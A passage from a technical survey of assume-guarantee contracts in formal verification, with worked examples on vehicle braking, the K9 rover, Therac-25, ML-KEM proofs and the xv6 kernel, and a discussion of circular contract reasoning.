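| Wet, b = 4 m/s² | Still | 17.5 m | 0 m | 17.5 m |
| Dry, b = 5 m/s² | Approaches at 1.5 m/s | 15 m | 3.75 m | 18.75 m |
| Wet, b = 4 m/s² | Approaches at 1.5 m/s | 17.5 m | 4.5 m | 22 m |

A 20 m sensor is enough for a wet road or for a walking pedestrian, but not for both together. With both, the vehicle is still moving at about 2.8 m/s when it hits the pedestrian. Separately, the two changes add 2.5 m and 3.75 m, which would bring the required range to 21.25 m. The combination requires more than that, because the vehicle takes half a second longer to stop on the wet road and the pedestrian keeps walking during that time. If one engineer relaxes the clause about the road, another relaxes the clause about the obstacle, and each checks the change against the original contract, both checks will succeed but the resulting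 contract will be unsafe.

An operator can also use the formula to trade one condition against another. With a sensor range of 20 m and a stationary obstacle, the vehicle is safe on any road that allows braking at about 3.4 m/s² or more. On a dry road, the same range is enough for obstacles approaching at less than 2 m/s. A cyclist approaching at 4 m/s would require a range of 25 m, but the operator could instead keep the 20 m sensor and limit the vehicle to about 8.4 m/s. The formula treats the sensor's range as fixed. A camera with a neural network has no fixed range, so an assumption about it has to state how often it may miss an obstacle.

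### An algorithm for finite-state systems

The vehicle's formula came from the laws of motion. A program that shares data with other programs has no such formula, but if it has finitely many states, a computer can search them all. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) shows how to derive an assumption from this search. It describes a component as a labelled transition system, a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an action.

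Their example is a writer program that shares a variable and a lock with another program. The writer acquires the lock, enters a "critical section" in which it changes the variable, leaves the section and releases the lock. The component consists of the writer and the lock, and the other program is the environment. The required property is that the two programs are never in their critical sections at the same time. The algorithm has four steps.

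1. **Compose the component with the property.** The combined diagram records what the writer is doing, who holds the lock and who is in a critical section. Any action that would break the property leads to a special error state.
2. **Hide the internal actions.** The algorithm removes the labels from the writer's own actions, because the environment has no control over them. It then merges states that look the same from outside.
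3. **Propagate errors backwards.** Suppose the environment has entered its critical section without the lock. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the writer can now take the lock and enter too, and the environment cannot stop it. The algorithm therefore marks this state as an error as well, and does the same for every state from which hidden actions alone can lead to an error. If the initial state becomes an error, no environment can make the component safe.
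4. **Make the result deterministic.** With some labels hidden, one sequence of environment actions may lead to several different states. The algorithm treats these as one combined state, and marks it as an error if any of its members is one. It then deletes the error state and all arrows into it.

The assumption is what remains. In the example, it has four states and permits the environment to enter its critical section only while holding the lock. One state is a "sink", which the algorithm adds for sequences that the component never allows, such as acquiring the lock twice in a row. The assumption does not need to forbid these sequences, so it allows anything after them.

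Giannakopoulou and colleagues prove that an environment meets the computed assumption if and only if the combined system has the property. They compare the construction to a game in which the component tries to reach the error state and the environment tries to prevent it. The assumption contains every winning strategy for the environment. The treatment of combined states in step 4 corresponds to rejecting the 14 m sensor, because in both cases an environment is ruled out if a safe outcome depends on a choice the component makes.

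### Learning the assumption from queries

The four-step algorithm yields nothing if it runs out of memory halfway. *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) therefore builds the assumption up from small guesses. It uses L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for reconstructing an unknown finite-state machine from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the machine accepts a given sequence of actions. An equivalence query tests whether a complete guess is right and, if it isn't, returns a sequence on which it is wrong. Here the unknown machine is the weakest assumption, and a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a system, answers the queries.

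Their example is a message channel made of two parts, Input and Output. Input receives a message from outside (the action *input*), passes it to Output (*send*) and waits for an acknowledgement (*ack*). Output delivers the message (*output*) and then acknowledges it. The property requires *input* and *output* to alternate, starting with *input*. Input is the component being checked, so the assumption concerns how Output uses *send*, *output* and *ack*.

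L* starts with membership queries about the shortest sequences. The model checker rejects *output* on its own, because it would deliver a message before any input. It accepts *send* and also *ack*, because Input takes no acknowledgement before it has sent something, so a sequence starting with *ack* cannot occur and cannot cause a violation. From these answers L* builds a guess with a single state, which permits *send* and *ack* at any time but never *output*.

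This guess is too weak. The model checker finds the run *input*, *send*, *ack*, *input*, in which two inputs arrive with no output between them. Output takes part only in the *send* and the *ack*, so L* must now distinguish the state after a *send* from the initial state. After a few more membership queries, it produces a guess with two states, in which an *ack* may not directly follow a *send*. Input has the property under this assumption, and Output satisfies the assumption. A proof rule then combines these two results into a proof that the whole channel has the property, and the learning stops.

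The two-state guess is stronger than the weakest assumption because it also forbids *output* after two *sends* in a row, although Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement. This makes no difference to the original Output. But if a designer replaces Output with a version that can accept several messages before it delivers one, the model checker finds the forbidden sequence *send*, *send*, *output*. A membership query shows that the sequence is harmless, so L* weakens the guess. Two guesses later it reaches the weakest assumption, which the new Output meets.

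The equivalence query thus becomes two checks, one on the component and one on the part that supplies its environment. If the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong guesses, and the engineer can learn something from each one even if the computer runs out of memory before the algorithm finishes. However, the second check needs a model of the other part, and nobody has a complete model of an environment such as a street. Without one, the algorithm must establish that the guess admits every harmless environment. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu note that this check is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

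### The Mars rover experiments

The researchers tried these methods on the control software of K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA's Ames Research Center. In this software, the executive carries out plans, and the condition checker watches for conditions that a plan depends on. The two share variables and use locks to avoid interfering with each other.

In 2002, Giannakopoulou and colleagues computed assumptions for the condition checker. For a property about simultaneous access to a variable, the combined diagram had 426 states. Merging reduced it to 18 states and error propagation to 10, and the final assumption had 12. Another property was that once the executive has read a certain variable, the checker must not read it until the executive has cleared it. For this property, merging reduced the diagram from 524 states to 9 and error propagation reduced it to 7, and the final assumption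 also had 7. This assumption required the executive to acquire a lock before reading the variable and keep it until clearing the variable.

The researchers reported at the time that the executive's design met this assumption. Later analyses of the same property found that it did not, perhaps because the team worked on several versions of the software. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh describe the fault in *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*. The executive sometimes read the variable, found that it referred to an irrelevant condition, and began waiting for a signal, which automatically released the lock before the executive had cleared the variable. The developer who formulated the property had expected it to hold. The fix was a statement that clears the variable before the executive decides whether the condition matters.

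Whether the method saves effort depends on the system. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) report larger experiments in *Learning to divide and conquer*. The systems they tested included a model of flight software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which several programs compete for resources and the rover must never drive and communicate at the same time. The table compares results from the three projects.

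| System | Whole system in one search | Component by component |
|---|---|---|
| K9, design model | 3,630 states, 0.5 s | 464 states in the largest search, 8.6 s in all |
| K9, Java code | 153,132 states, 953 MB, over 12 minutes | 53,215 states, 256 MB and nearly 5 minutes for the largest check |
| Exploration Rovers, 5 programs | 28 s | 35 s |
| Exploration Rovers, 6 programs | Ran out of memory | 92 s |
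| Petrol station with 5 customers | 0.8 s | 47 s |

Learning an assumption usually takes longer than checking the whole system directly, because it repeats the search for each guess. Its usefulness depends on whether the system is too large to fit in memory and on how many actions the assumption may mention. With all the shared actions available, the assumption for three rover programs had grown to 501 states when the run hit its limit. Păsăreanu and colleagues then started with a few actions and added others only when a false alarm showed that they mattered. With this method, the largest assumption had 8 states and the run took under 5 seconds.

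### Inductive invariants, one component at a time

Finite-state methods can check a protocol for three servers or five, but not for every possible number of servers. For that, engineers use an inductive invariant, a formula that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and implies the safety property. Finding one is hard because every step of the whole system must preserve it. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, split the system into components and look for a smaller invariant for each, under an assumption about the others. Together, the local invariants form an invariant for the whole system.

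The first benchmark was Two Phase Commit, a protocol that several databases use to agree whether to accept or abandon a transaction. The tool Endive took 34.8 s to find an invariant for the whole protocol, and 6.1, 15.4 and 30.4 s for its three components. Splitting the protocol therefore saves time only if the searches run in parallel.

The second benchmark, a version of Raft that runs at MongoDB, shows a bigger difference. Endive found no invariant for the whole protocol, so the researchers constructed one by hand, with a proof of 1,686 steps. After the split, the proofs for the three components took 61, 123 and 188 steps. Endive found the invariant for the smallest component in 20 s but failed on the other two, so people wrote those invariants. They also wrote all the assumptions in both benchmarks, a task that Dardik and Kang consider a research problem in its own right.

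The hand-written assumptions make the argument easier to follow. One of them is that each election term has at most one leader. The component that runs elections guarantees this, and the component that copies the log of client requests assumes it. An engineer replacing the election scheme can see from the contract what the new one must guarantee.

### How far an environment may deviate

Engineers often have a model of the environment and want to know how wrong it can be before the system becomes unsafe. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) represent an error in the model as a set of extra transitions. They define a system's robustness as all the maximal sets of transitions that can be added to the environment without violating the safety property.

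There can be several such sets, since one arrow may be harmless only while another is absent. The four cases for the vehicle have the same structure. If the sensor range is 20 m and the engineer starts by assuming a dry road and a still obstacle, she can also allow either a wet road or a walking pedestrian, but not both. Each is a largest safe change, and neither contains the other.

They applied the idea to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses, several of them fatal. In the normal workflow, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses enter, waits until the beam is ready and presses "b" to fire. The machine must not fire X-rays until a part called the flattener has rotated into place. Ordinary verification considers only this workflow, so it finds both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, safe.

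The robustness calculation distinguishes the Therac-20 from the Therac-25. If the nurse selects electrons, goes back with the arrow key and changes to X-rays, the Therac-20 remains safe because its hardware blocks the beam until the flattener is in place. The Therac-25 had no such interlock, so a quick nurse could fire the beam before the flattener was in place. This fault caused real overdoses. Meira-Góes and colleagues then changed the model so that the terminal ignores the keyboard until the flattener is in place. By the same calculation, the new design is as robust as the Therac-20.

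The number of possible deviations grows very fast. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, use a factory cell with one machine and a buffer that holds one part. Its diagram has only 6 states and 3 actions, but there are 101 arrows to add, so 2¹⁰¹ sets of arrows to consider. Most of the arrows are physically impossible, such as one in which the machine produces a part from nothing. The researchers had language models pick out the plausible arrows, then checked every combination of those.

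GPT-5.2 listed 18 arrows for the factory cell, and the researchers judged 16 of them feasible. According to the calculation, the controller tolerates 15 of the 18 together. The controller does not tolerate a failed unloading, in which the part stays in the buffer but the controller proceeds as if it were gone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed 26 arrows, which were too many for the calculation to finish within 24 hours.

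Omissions from the list of faults are a greater concern than slow calculations. For a communication protocol, Claude listed 60 feasible faults and GPT listed 10, but only 5 appeared on both lists. GPT therefore missed at least 55 feasible faults, which a robustness result based on its list does not cover. Newer models may miss fewer, but the calculation cannot detect an omission, whoever draws up the list.

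### Limits of a computed assumption

All these methods face state explosion, because each component added to a system can multiply the number of states. Step 4 of the 2002 algorithm can also take exponential time, although Giannakopoulou and colleagues found that on the rover the earlier steps had removed nearly all the ambiguity that makes this step slow.

Positions and speeds cause a different difficulty because they take infinitely many values. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu propose replacing exact values with a few yes-or-no facts and adding facts when a false alarm shows they are needed, though for some systems this process never ends. In their example, a program takes the remainder of a number after division by 5 and tests whether the result is greater than 5. If the model records only whether the number is zero or positive, the test appears able to succeed. Also recording whether the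 number is greater than 5 removes the false alarm.

A computed assumption can also be correct but hard to read. For the simultaneous-access property on K9, the researchers expected the assumption that the executive uses the lock whenever it accesses the variable, but the computed 12-state assumption was weaker. An executive that holds the lock can read only values it has written itself, so the assumption placed no restriction on runs in which the executive reads anything else. Few people would recognise this reasoning from a diagram of the assumption.

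An engineer may therefore prefer a stronger assumption that is easier to check. For the vehicle, it could have three clauses: a detection range of 20 m, a braking rate of 5 m/s² and obstacles no faster than 1.5 m/s. This excludes some safe situations, such as a wet road with no pedestrians, but the operator can check each clause with one measurement, and a monitor can do so while the vehicle drives. The engineer can still use the formula to confirm that the three clauses together are sufficient.

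The weakest assumption also depends on which variables it may mention. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that allowing more actions can only make it weaker. For instance, if the operator cannot measure the grip, the vehicle needs a range of 17.5 m for still obstacles even on dry days, because the road might be wet.

A variable missing from the model is a more serious problem. The formula for the vehicle omits the time the brakes take to build up pressure, so it gives the weakest assumption for a vehicle with instant brakes, and real brakes are not instant. As a result, a 20 m sensor satisfies the formula for a walking pedestrian on a dry road, even though a brake delay of 0.2 s leads to a collision in that case.

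Something similar happened on K9. The researchers found the executive's fault in the Java code too. After correcting it, they rechecked the code against the assumption they had computed from the design. The whole subsystem had the property, but the condition checker failed when checked alone under that assumption. At a developer's request, the researchers had built a further condition into the design model: the executive accesses the variable only while it holds the lock. The algorithm had treated this condition as a fact about the system and left it out of the assumption. Once the researchers added it as a clause, the condition checker passed.

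## Proving that one component supplies what another assumes

Someone has to show that a written or computed assumption holds. If another component supplies the assumed condition and has its own model, they can prove it. By the simplest rule, if M₁ has property P under assumption A, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together have P. The derivation is the same as the earlier one for a component and its environment, with M₂ as the environment. The search for an assumption about the message channel ended with this rule, with Input as M₁ and Output as M₂.

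The second premise is hard to meet because M₂ must satisfy A in all circumstances. A camera can report obstacles in time only if it can see them, so its supplier will offer a contract with its own assumption. The engineer then must combine the two contracts and work out what the combined system assumes.

### Operations on contracts

The formulas are simplest for saturated contracts, in which G contains every behaviour outside A. Incer Romeo gives formulas for eight operations on such contracts. Composition and the quotient are the most useful here, and both build on refinement, an ordering of contracts.

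**Refinement** is for replacing one component with another. A contract (A, G) refines (A′, G′) when

A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′.

A new contract refines an old one if it accepts every environment the old one accepted and permits no behaviour the old one ruled out. Suppose a sensor's contract guarantees a report within 0.3 s in clear air, by day or night. A contract that guarantees a report within 0.2 s, by day or night, in clear air or light fog, refines it, so an engineer can install the new sensor without redoing the proof of the system. A contract that guarantees a report within 0.1 s but only in daylight does not refine it, because the old contract also covers night.

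**Composition** gives the contract of a system built from two components:

C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂).

The guarantee is easy to understand, since both components keep theirs. The assumption follows from asking which environments E suit both components. Together with the first component, E must give the second what it assumes, and the other way round:

E ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂ and E ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁.

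Every behaviour in E must therefore lie in A₂ or outside G₁, and also in A₁ or outside G₂. In a saturated contract, everything outside G₁ lies in A₁, and everything outside G₂ lies in A₂, so the condition on E simplifies to the assumption in the formula.

The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) allows one component's guarantee to replace part of the other's assumption. It also admits runs in which a component has broken its guarantee, but this does no harm because such runs cannot occur if both components implement their contracts.

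**The quotient** specifies a missing component. If C = (A, G) is the contract for the whole system and C₁ the contract of a part that the builder already has, then

C/C₁ = (A ∩ G₁, (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁)).

The missing component may rely on the system's assumption and the existing part's guarantee. It must deliver the system's guarantee and whatever the existing part assumes. A contract completes the system exactly when it refines the quotient, so the quotient leaves a supplier as much freedom as possible. Incer Romeo also derives the opposite extreme, a contract for a backup component that duplicates the existing part's guarantee and keeps providing it if that part fails.

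A component can also have several contracts, such as one for timing and one for power. The standard way to combine them, conjunction, takes the union of their assumptions. Incer Romeo objects that this demands too much. Suppose a device maintains its data rate only when its input is fast enough, and stays within its power limit only below a certain temperature. Conjunction requires the device to accept hot environments as long as the input is fast enough. Incer Romeo's alternative, merging, takes the intersection instead.

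In the wheel-braking system with its two redundant signals, merging the timing and safety contracts exposed a case that engineers had missed when they combined them by hand. The safety contract guaranteed a valid brake command if there was no double fault, but it didn't rule out a valid command during one. The system could therefore satisfy its contract with two faults present, and Incer Romeo thinks the designer should at least know this.

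### A vehicle built from two units

In the original contract for the delivery vehicle, the component was the braking controller and everything else was environment. Suppose the builder now buys a perception unit, consisting of the sensor and its software, and a braking unit, consisting of the controller and the brakes. The suppliers offer these contracts:

| Unit | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
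| Perception | Visibility is adequate | It reports an obstacle within 0.3 s of the moment when the obstacle is 20 m ahead |
| Braking | The road is dry | It slows the vehicle by at least 5 m/s², starting no later than 0.2 s after the report and continuing until standstill |

The two delays add up to half a second, which the original contract allowed for the controller alone. That half second now starts when the obstacle is 20 m away, instead of when it is reported, as before.

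At 10 m/s, the vehicle covers up to 3 m before the report, so at least 17 m remain. It covers another 2 m before the brakes act and 10 m while braking. It therefore stops within 12 m of the report, with at least 5 m to spare.

Restated in terms of distance, the braking contract guarantees that the vehicle stops short of the obstacle if the road is dry, the speed is at most 10 m/s, the obstacle is stationary, and its distance when reported is more than 12 m. The last condition concerns a signal between the two units. The operator of the finished vehicle cannot check this condition, so it should not appear in the composed system's contract.

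Consider any run in which visibility is adequate, the road is dry, the speed is at most 10 m/s and a stationary obstacle lies in the path from 20 m or more away. If the perception unit reports within 0.3 s, the obstacle is at least 17 m ahead, so the run meets both assumptions and belongs to A₁ ∩ A₂. If the unit reports later, it has broken its guarantee, so the run belongs to ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂). Either way, the run satisfies the composed assumption. The condition about the 12 m can go, which leaves this contract:

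*Provided that visibility is adequate, the road is dry, the vehicle goes no faster than 10 m/s, and a stationary obstacle lies in its path from at least 20 m away, the vehicle comes to a standstill before it reaches the obstacle.*

| Clause | What becomes of it |
|---|---|
| Report within 0.3 s | Disappears into the system |
| Obstacle more than 12 m ahead at the report | Disappears, because the perception unit and the speed limit ensure it |
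| Full braking within 0.2 s of the report | Disappears into the system |
| Speed of at most 10 m/s | Remains until the builder adds a speed limiter with a contract of its own |
| Adequate visibility | Remains as an assumption about the world |
| Dry road | Remains as an assumption about the world |
| Stationary obstacle in the path from 20 m away | Remains as an assumption about the world |

The perception unit's guarantee covers only obstacles that are 20 m ahead at some moment. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van at 8 m was never an obstacle at 20 m, so neither supplier has broken a contract if the vehicle hits him.

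Incer Romeo simplifies the assumption for two amplifiers in series in the same way. The first copies any input voltage below 2, and the second copies any voltage below 1. The formula yields an assumption with three alternatives, each mentioning the wire between the amplifiers. Since the first amplifier copies its input, the assumption reduces to an input voltage below 1. The simplification uses one amplifier's guarantee to rewrite the other's assumption. Doing this in both directions at once is unsound, because each component might then rely on the other without either being safe.

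The quotient helps if the builder owns the braking unit and has yet to buy the perception unit. The perception unit must ensure that more than 12 m remain when it reports. At 10 m/s it can take almost 0.8 s to report, so the unit with the 0.3 s delay is faster than the vehicle needs, and a cheaper one that takes 0.7 s would do.

If the builder leaves the dry road out of the system's assumption, the formula produces a requirement that no supplier could meet. The braking unit still assumes a dry road, and the quotient requires the missing part to guarantee everything the existing part assumes, so the sensor would have to keep the road dry. An impossible requirement like this is a sign that the system contract lacks an assumption about the world.

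### What the tools check and what they compute

For a system with more than two components, the engineer needs a list of everything left to prove. Cimatti and Tonetta show in *A Property-Based Proof System for Contract-Based Design* that n component contracts correctly decompose a system contract exactly when n + 1 conditions hold. The first condition is that the components' saturated guarantees together imply the system's guarantee. The other n conditions require, for each component, that the system's assumption and the other components' guarantees together imply that component's assumption.

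The vehicle has three such conditions. The perception unit's assumption follows immediately, because the system already assumes adequate visibility. Proving the braking unit's assumption requires checking that 17 m is more than 12 m. The third condition is that the vehicle stops in time if both units satisfy their contracts.

OCRA automates this method. The designer writes the contracts in Othello, a language for statements about events, delays and continuously changing quantities such as speed, and names the contracts meant to establish each higher-level one. The tool then generates the conditions and passes them to a solver. In the wheel-braking example, the designers split the system into a control unit and a hydraulic part, then the control unit into two redundant subunits and a switch, and each subunit into a monitor and a command part. The proof has the shape of a tree, and a designer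 who changes a monitor has to recheck only the conditions that mention its contract. An algorithm can always settle the conditions if the contracts contain only discrete events, but not necessarily if they contain continuous quantities.

AGREE also checks component contracts against the requirements of a larger system. With either tool, the designer supplies the system contract and the tool checks whether the parts establish it. Pacti, an open-source tool, instead computes the system contract or the missing component's contract and removes the internal variables. It handles contracts in propositional logic or linear arithmetic. At a fixed speed of 10 m/s, the vehicle's contracts are linear because it travels one metre every tenth of a second. If the speed varies, the braking distance v²/(2a) contains a square, which linear arithmetic cannot express.

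Until recently, Pacti also had no way to express what must happen over time. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) adds this for a restricted kind of temporal formula called GR(1), which states what holds at the start, what holds at every step, and what must happen again and again.

The hard part is removing an internal variable y from such formulas. If y occurs in an assumption φ, the tool looks for a condition without y that, together with the rest of the specification Γ, implies φ. The exact answer is ∀y (Γ ⇒ φ). If y occurs in a guarantee φ, the tool looks for a condition without y that follows from φ and Γ, and the exact answer is ∃y (Γ ∧ φ). The vehicle needs the first to remove the 12 m condition from the assumption, and the second to combine "report within 0.3 s" and "brakes within 0.2 s of the report" into "brakes within 0.5 s".

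Sometimes the exact answer is not a GR(1) formula. The tool then returns a conservative GR(1) approximation, so the computed assumption may be stronger than necessary and the guarantee weaker than the exact one. Narter and colleagues compared their method with an exact method based on automata. The exact method was faster when there were many variables to remove or few conditions that must hold again and again, and theirs was faster otherwise.

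Their example is an emergency braking system that works in steps of one second. A supervisor reads the distance to an obstacle and commands a speed, which the car follows to within 0.5 m/s. The car's contract assumes that the supervisor commands it to move again and again. The supervisor guarantees this if the road ahead is clear again and again, so the only remaining assumption is about the traffic. In an earlier design, the supervisor assumed that the "urgent" signal was absent again and again, and that the "warning" signal was too. Both assumptions can hold while the two signals alternate forever and the car never moves. Narter and colleagues therefore required both signals to be absent at the same time, again and again.

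They also use the quotient to specify a supervisor for a given car. The car's speed at the next step must keep it at least 1 m from the obstacle. If the obstacle is 5 m away, the car may go at most 4 m/s. The car can exceed the commanded speed by 0.5 m/s, so the supervisor may command at most 3.5 m/s. This contract assumes that the obstacle is never closer than 1.5 m, the distance at which the highest permitted command is zero.

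### A joint between two provers

Programmers apply the same rules to functions that call one another. For example, mlkem-native implements the key-agreement standard ML-KEM in AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library. ML-KEM calculates with remainders modulo the prime q = 3,329. Taking the remainder after every addition and multiplication would be too slow, so fast implementations let the numbers grow and reduce them only when they might otherwise overflow their 16-bit integers, which hold values up to 32,767. Each function is therefore correct only for inputs below some bound, and it must keep its outputs below the next function's input bound.

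Amazon Science's *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon* describes how the developers record these bounds as contracts in the C code. CBMC (C Bounded Model Checker) checks each function against its contract. When one function calls another, CBMC uses the called function's contract instead of its code. In one function, a first step brings each number between −q/2 and q/2, and a second moves it into the range from 0 to q − 1. CBMC confirms that the output range of the first step fits the input range of the second. Tests often miss such errors because typical values lie far below the worst case, so an overflow may first appear in production, in a different function from the one that somebody changed.

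*Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) uses mlkem-native to measure how well this scales. It calls the two halves of the method "enforce" and "replace", and they match the two premises of the basic rule. The first checks the called function against its contract, and the second puts the contract in the function's place. One of the test functions reduces a vector of two, three or four polynomials by calling the same routine for each. With contracts, the tool checks that routine once, however many calls there are. But that check ran out of time when the tool wrote out the routine's loop over all 256 coefficients step by step. mlkem-native's own proofs avoid this by giving the loop a contract too.

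CBMC works on C, but the most speed-critical routines are in hand-optimised assembly code, so CBMC assumes their contracts. People prove separately that the assembly code keeps to its bounds, using HOL Light, an interactive theorem prover, to write proofs about machine instructions. The statement proved in HOL Light is about registers and memory addresses, while the one assumed in CBMC is about arrays in C, and no program compares them. Amazon Science lists "the manual bridge between the two verification stacks" among the remaining risks.

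Whoever maintains the bridge has to compare the bounds in two directions, as in refinement. The input range that CBMC establishes at the call must lie within the range that the HOL Light theorem assumes, and the output range that the theorem guarantees must lie within the range that CBMC assumes. The data layout and the areas of memory that the routine may change must also match.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the C contract for an assembly routine states that its outputs stay below 4q in absolute value, and the C code then adds two of them. The sum stays below 8q, or 26,632, which fits into a signed 16-bit integer. Somebody then speeds up the assembly code in a way that raises the bound to 5q, and proves the new bound in HOL Light, but forgets to change the C contract. The sum can now come close to 10q, or 33,290, which overflows, yet all the HOL Light and CBMC proofs still succeed.

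Kostic (2026), in *AWS-LC Deploying Formally Verified PQ Crypto at Scale*, explains that the team keeps proofs in step with the code through continuous integration, which runs checks automatically as developers change the code. This catches a proof that no longer fits its own code, but it would not catch the mismatch in the example, where each proof fits its code and only the two statements disagree. Developers could prevent this mismatch by generating both statements from a single file, or catch some cases by checking the bounds at the boundary during tests.

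Even so, the proofs allowed Amazon to use aggressively optimised code, which roughly doubled the speed of ML-KEM in AWS-LC. On one type of server, key generation went from 30,899 to 65,146 operations per second. Proofs of individual routines are also taking less work. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* (Kostic and Chapman, 2026) reports that the team wrote all the HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM by hand. For a central routine of the signature standard ML-DSA and that routine's inverse, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the proof, using the ML-KEM proof as a pattern. This took two weeks, including human corrections. A second routine, whose ML-KEM version had needed 2,800 lines of proof for 150 lines of code, took one week. As such proofs become common, a larger share of the remaining risk lies in the statements that join them.

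### Testing a component against an assumption

A proof that M₂ satisfies A needs a model of M₂, but a supplier may have only a device or a large program. In *Assume-Guarantee Testing*, Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2005) proposed testing the components instead. Designers split a system requirement into an assumption and a local requirement for each component. Testers run each component on its own and check its runs against its part of the requirement. The researchers applied this method to a multi-threaded NASA program, treating each thread as a component.

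Testing components separately covers more behaviour per test than testing the whole system, because the basic rule also holds for individual runs. Suppose a tester records 1,000 runs in which the perception unit reports an obstacle within 0.3 s, and 1,000 runs in which the braking unit stops the vehicle within 12 m of the report. Any perception run can be paired with any braking run, and the vehicle stops in time in all million combinations. The conclusion covers only behaviour that occurred in the tests, so it would miss an untested kind of obstacle that takes the perception unit a full second to report.

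The method can also find a fault in a run that ended without a collision. Suppose the assembled vehicle stops 1 m short of an obstacle. The log records that the report came after 0.9 s, with 11 m left, and that the brakes happened to respond at once. An ordinary test would pass this run, but a check against the 12 m condition flags it, because with a brake delay of 0.2 s, which the contract permits, the vehicle would have hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s.

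A report after 0.6 s violates the perception unit's contract, but the vehicle still stops in time. Checking against the weakest assumption, a delay of less than 0.8 s, distinguishes harmless violations like this one from dangerous ones.

### Extending the proof downwards

An engineer can also shrink the trusted base by verifying a layer below the program, such as its operating system. The assumptions about that layer in the program's proof then become theorems.

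Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, did this for xv6, a small Unix-like operating system. Its kernel, the part that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Their theorem is about the initial contents of the disk and the 8,725 machine instructions compiled from this code. It therefore doesn't depend on the compiler and linker being correct, because the proof would have failed if either had introduced a fault that broke the theorem.

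The theorem describes what appears on the console. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a list of error messages. To prove this, Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the shell and several other programs, assuming that the kernel's system calls behave as specified, and then proved that the kernel meets the specification. The kernel proof in turn relies on a model of a computer with eight RISC-V processor cores, memory, a disk controller and serial ports. In this model, the cores can interleave their steps in any order, interrupts can arrive at any moment and the power can fail at any point.

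The theorem implies that no user program, verified or not, can corrupt the kernel's memory. The proof therefore discharges an exclusion clause for all programs, including those not yet written.

The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework. AI agents wrote most of the detailed proofs, about 1.6 million lines, while the researchers designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V model, which shows that the lowest layer can be wrong too. A failed proof can reveal an error that makes the modelled processor behave worse than the specification intends, but an error that makes it behave better than a real chip can go unnoticed because it makes the proof easier.

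The theorem restricts what the system may print, but a system that printed nothing would satisfy it, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it responds. The theorem does not rule out one process reading another's data. If the user overwrites the shell program on the disk, the theorem no longer restricts the console output, even after a restart, though the kernel still protects itself. The trusted base consists of the proof checker and the model of the computer. In that model, every core sees writes to memory in a single order. The RISC-V standard also permits chips that reorder writes, and the theorem does not apply to those chips.

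## Contracts that hold for the wrong reason

A system that printed nothing would satisfy the theorem about xv6. Contracts have a similar weakness, because the assembled system can crash or never do anything even when every component implements its contract and every proof is valid. This can happen when components rely on each other in a circle, when no environment can meet an assumption, or when a component makes its own assumption false. A proof checker accepts all of these, so engineers have to look for them separately.

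### Components that rely on each other

In the basic composition rule, M₂ satisfies the assumption without help from M₁, but real components often depend on each other. Suppose the vehicle's speed limiter keeps the vehicle at or below 10 m/s if its speedometer is accurate, and the speedometer is accurate at speeds up to 10 m/s but not above. These two guarantees alone do not prove that the vehicle never exceeds 10 m/s.

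*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) examines this kind of argument with two tiny programs. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Both variables start at 0. The first program guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d always is, and the second guarantees that d is always 0, assuming that c always is. Together they keep both variables at 0. This conclusion does not depend on the details of the programs, because whichever program changed its output first would break its guarantee while its assumption still held, which its contract rules out.

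Now suppose the contracts say "is eventually 1" instead of "is always 0". The same programs meet the new contracts, because each copies a 1 if the other ever produces one. But neither ever produces a 1, so both variables stay at 0 and both guarantees fail. The earlier argument no longer works because a program can break a promise to do something eventually without breaking it at any particular moment. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

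The two examples differ in the kind of property they use. A run that violates a safety property, such as "the speed never exceeds 10 m/s", does so at a particular moment. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, or again and again, and no finite part of a run can show that it never will. Two delivery vehicles might meet at a narrow gate, each with a contract to drive on eventually if the other does. Both could wait there forever without violating either contract.

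### Why a guarantee must outlast its assumption

Even with safety properties, the circular argument fails if components react to each other without delay. Suppose the first program instantly copies d to c, and the second instantly copies c to d. Both variables could then change from 0 to 1 in the same step. Each program would break its guarantee, but its assumption would fail in that same step, so neither would violate a contract of the form "if the other program's output is always 0, so is this program's output".

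Abadi and Lamport's stricter definition of a contract excludes this case by requiring the guarantee to hold for one step longer than the assumption. The instant copier doesn't meet this requirement. If d is 0 through step n and becomes 1 at step n + 1, then c also becomes 1 at step n + 1, when the guarantee should still hold. A program that copies with a delay of one step does meet it, because at step n + 1 it outputs the value that d had at step n. Jonsson and Tsay express this kind of contract in ordinary linear-time temporal logic, using operators that refer to the past.

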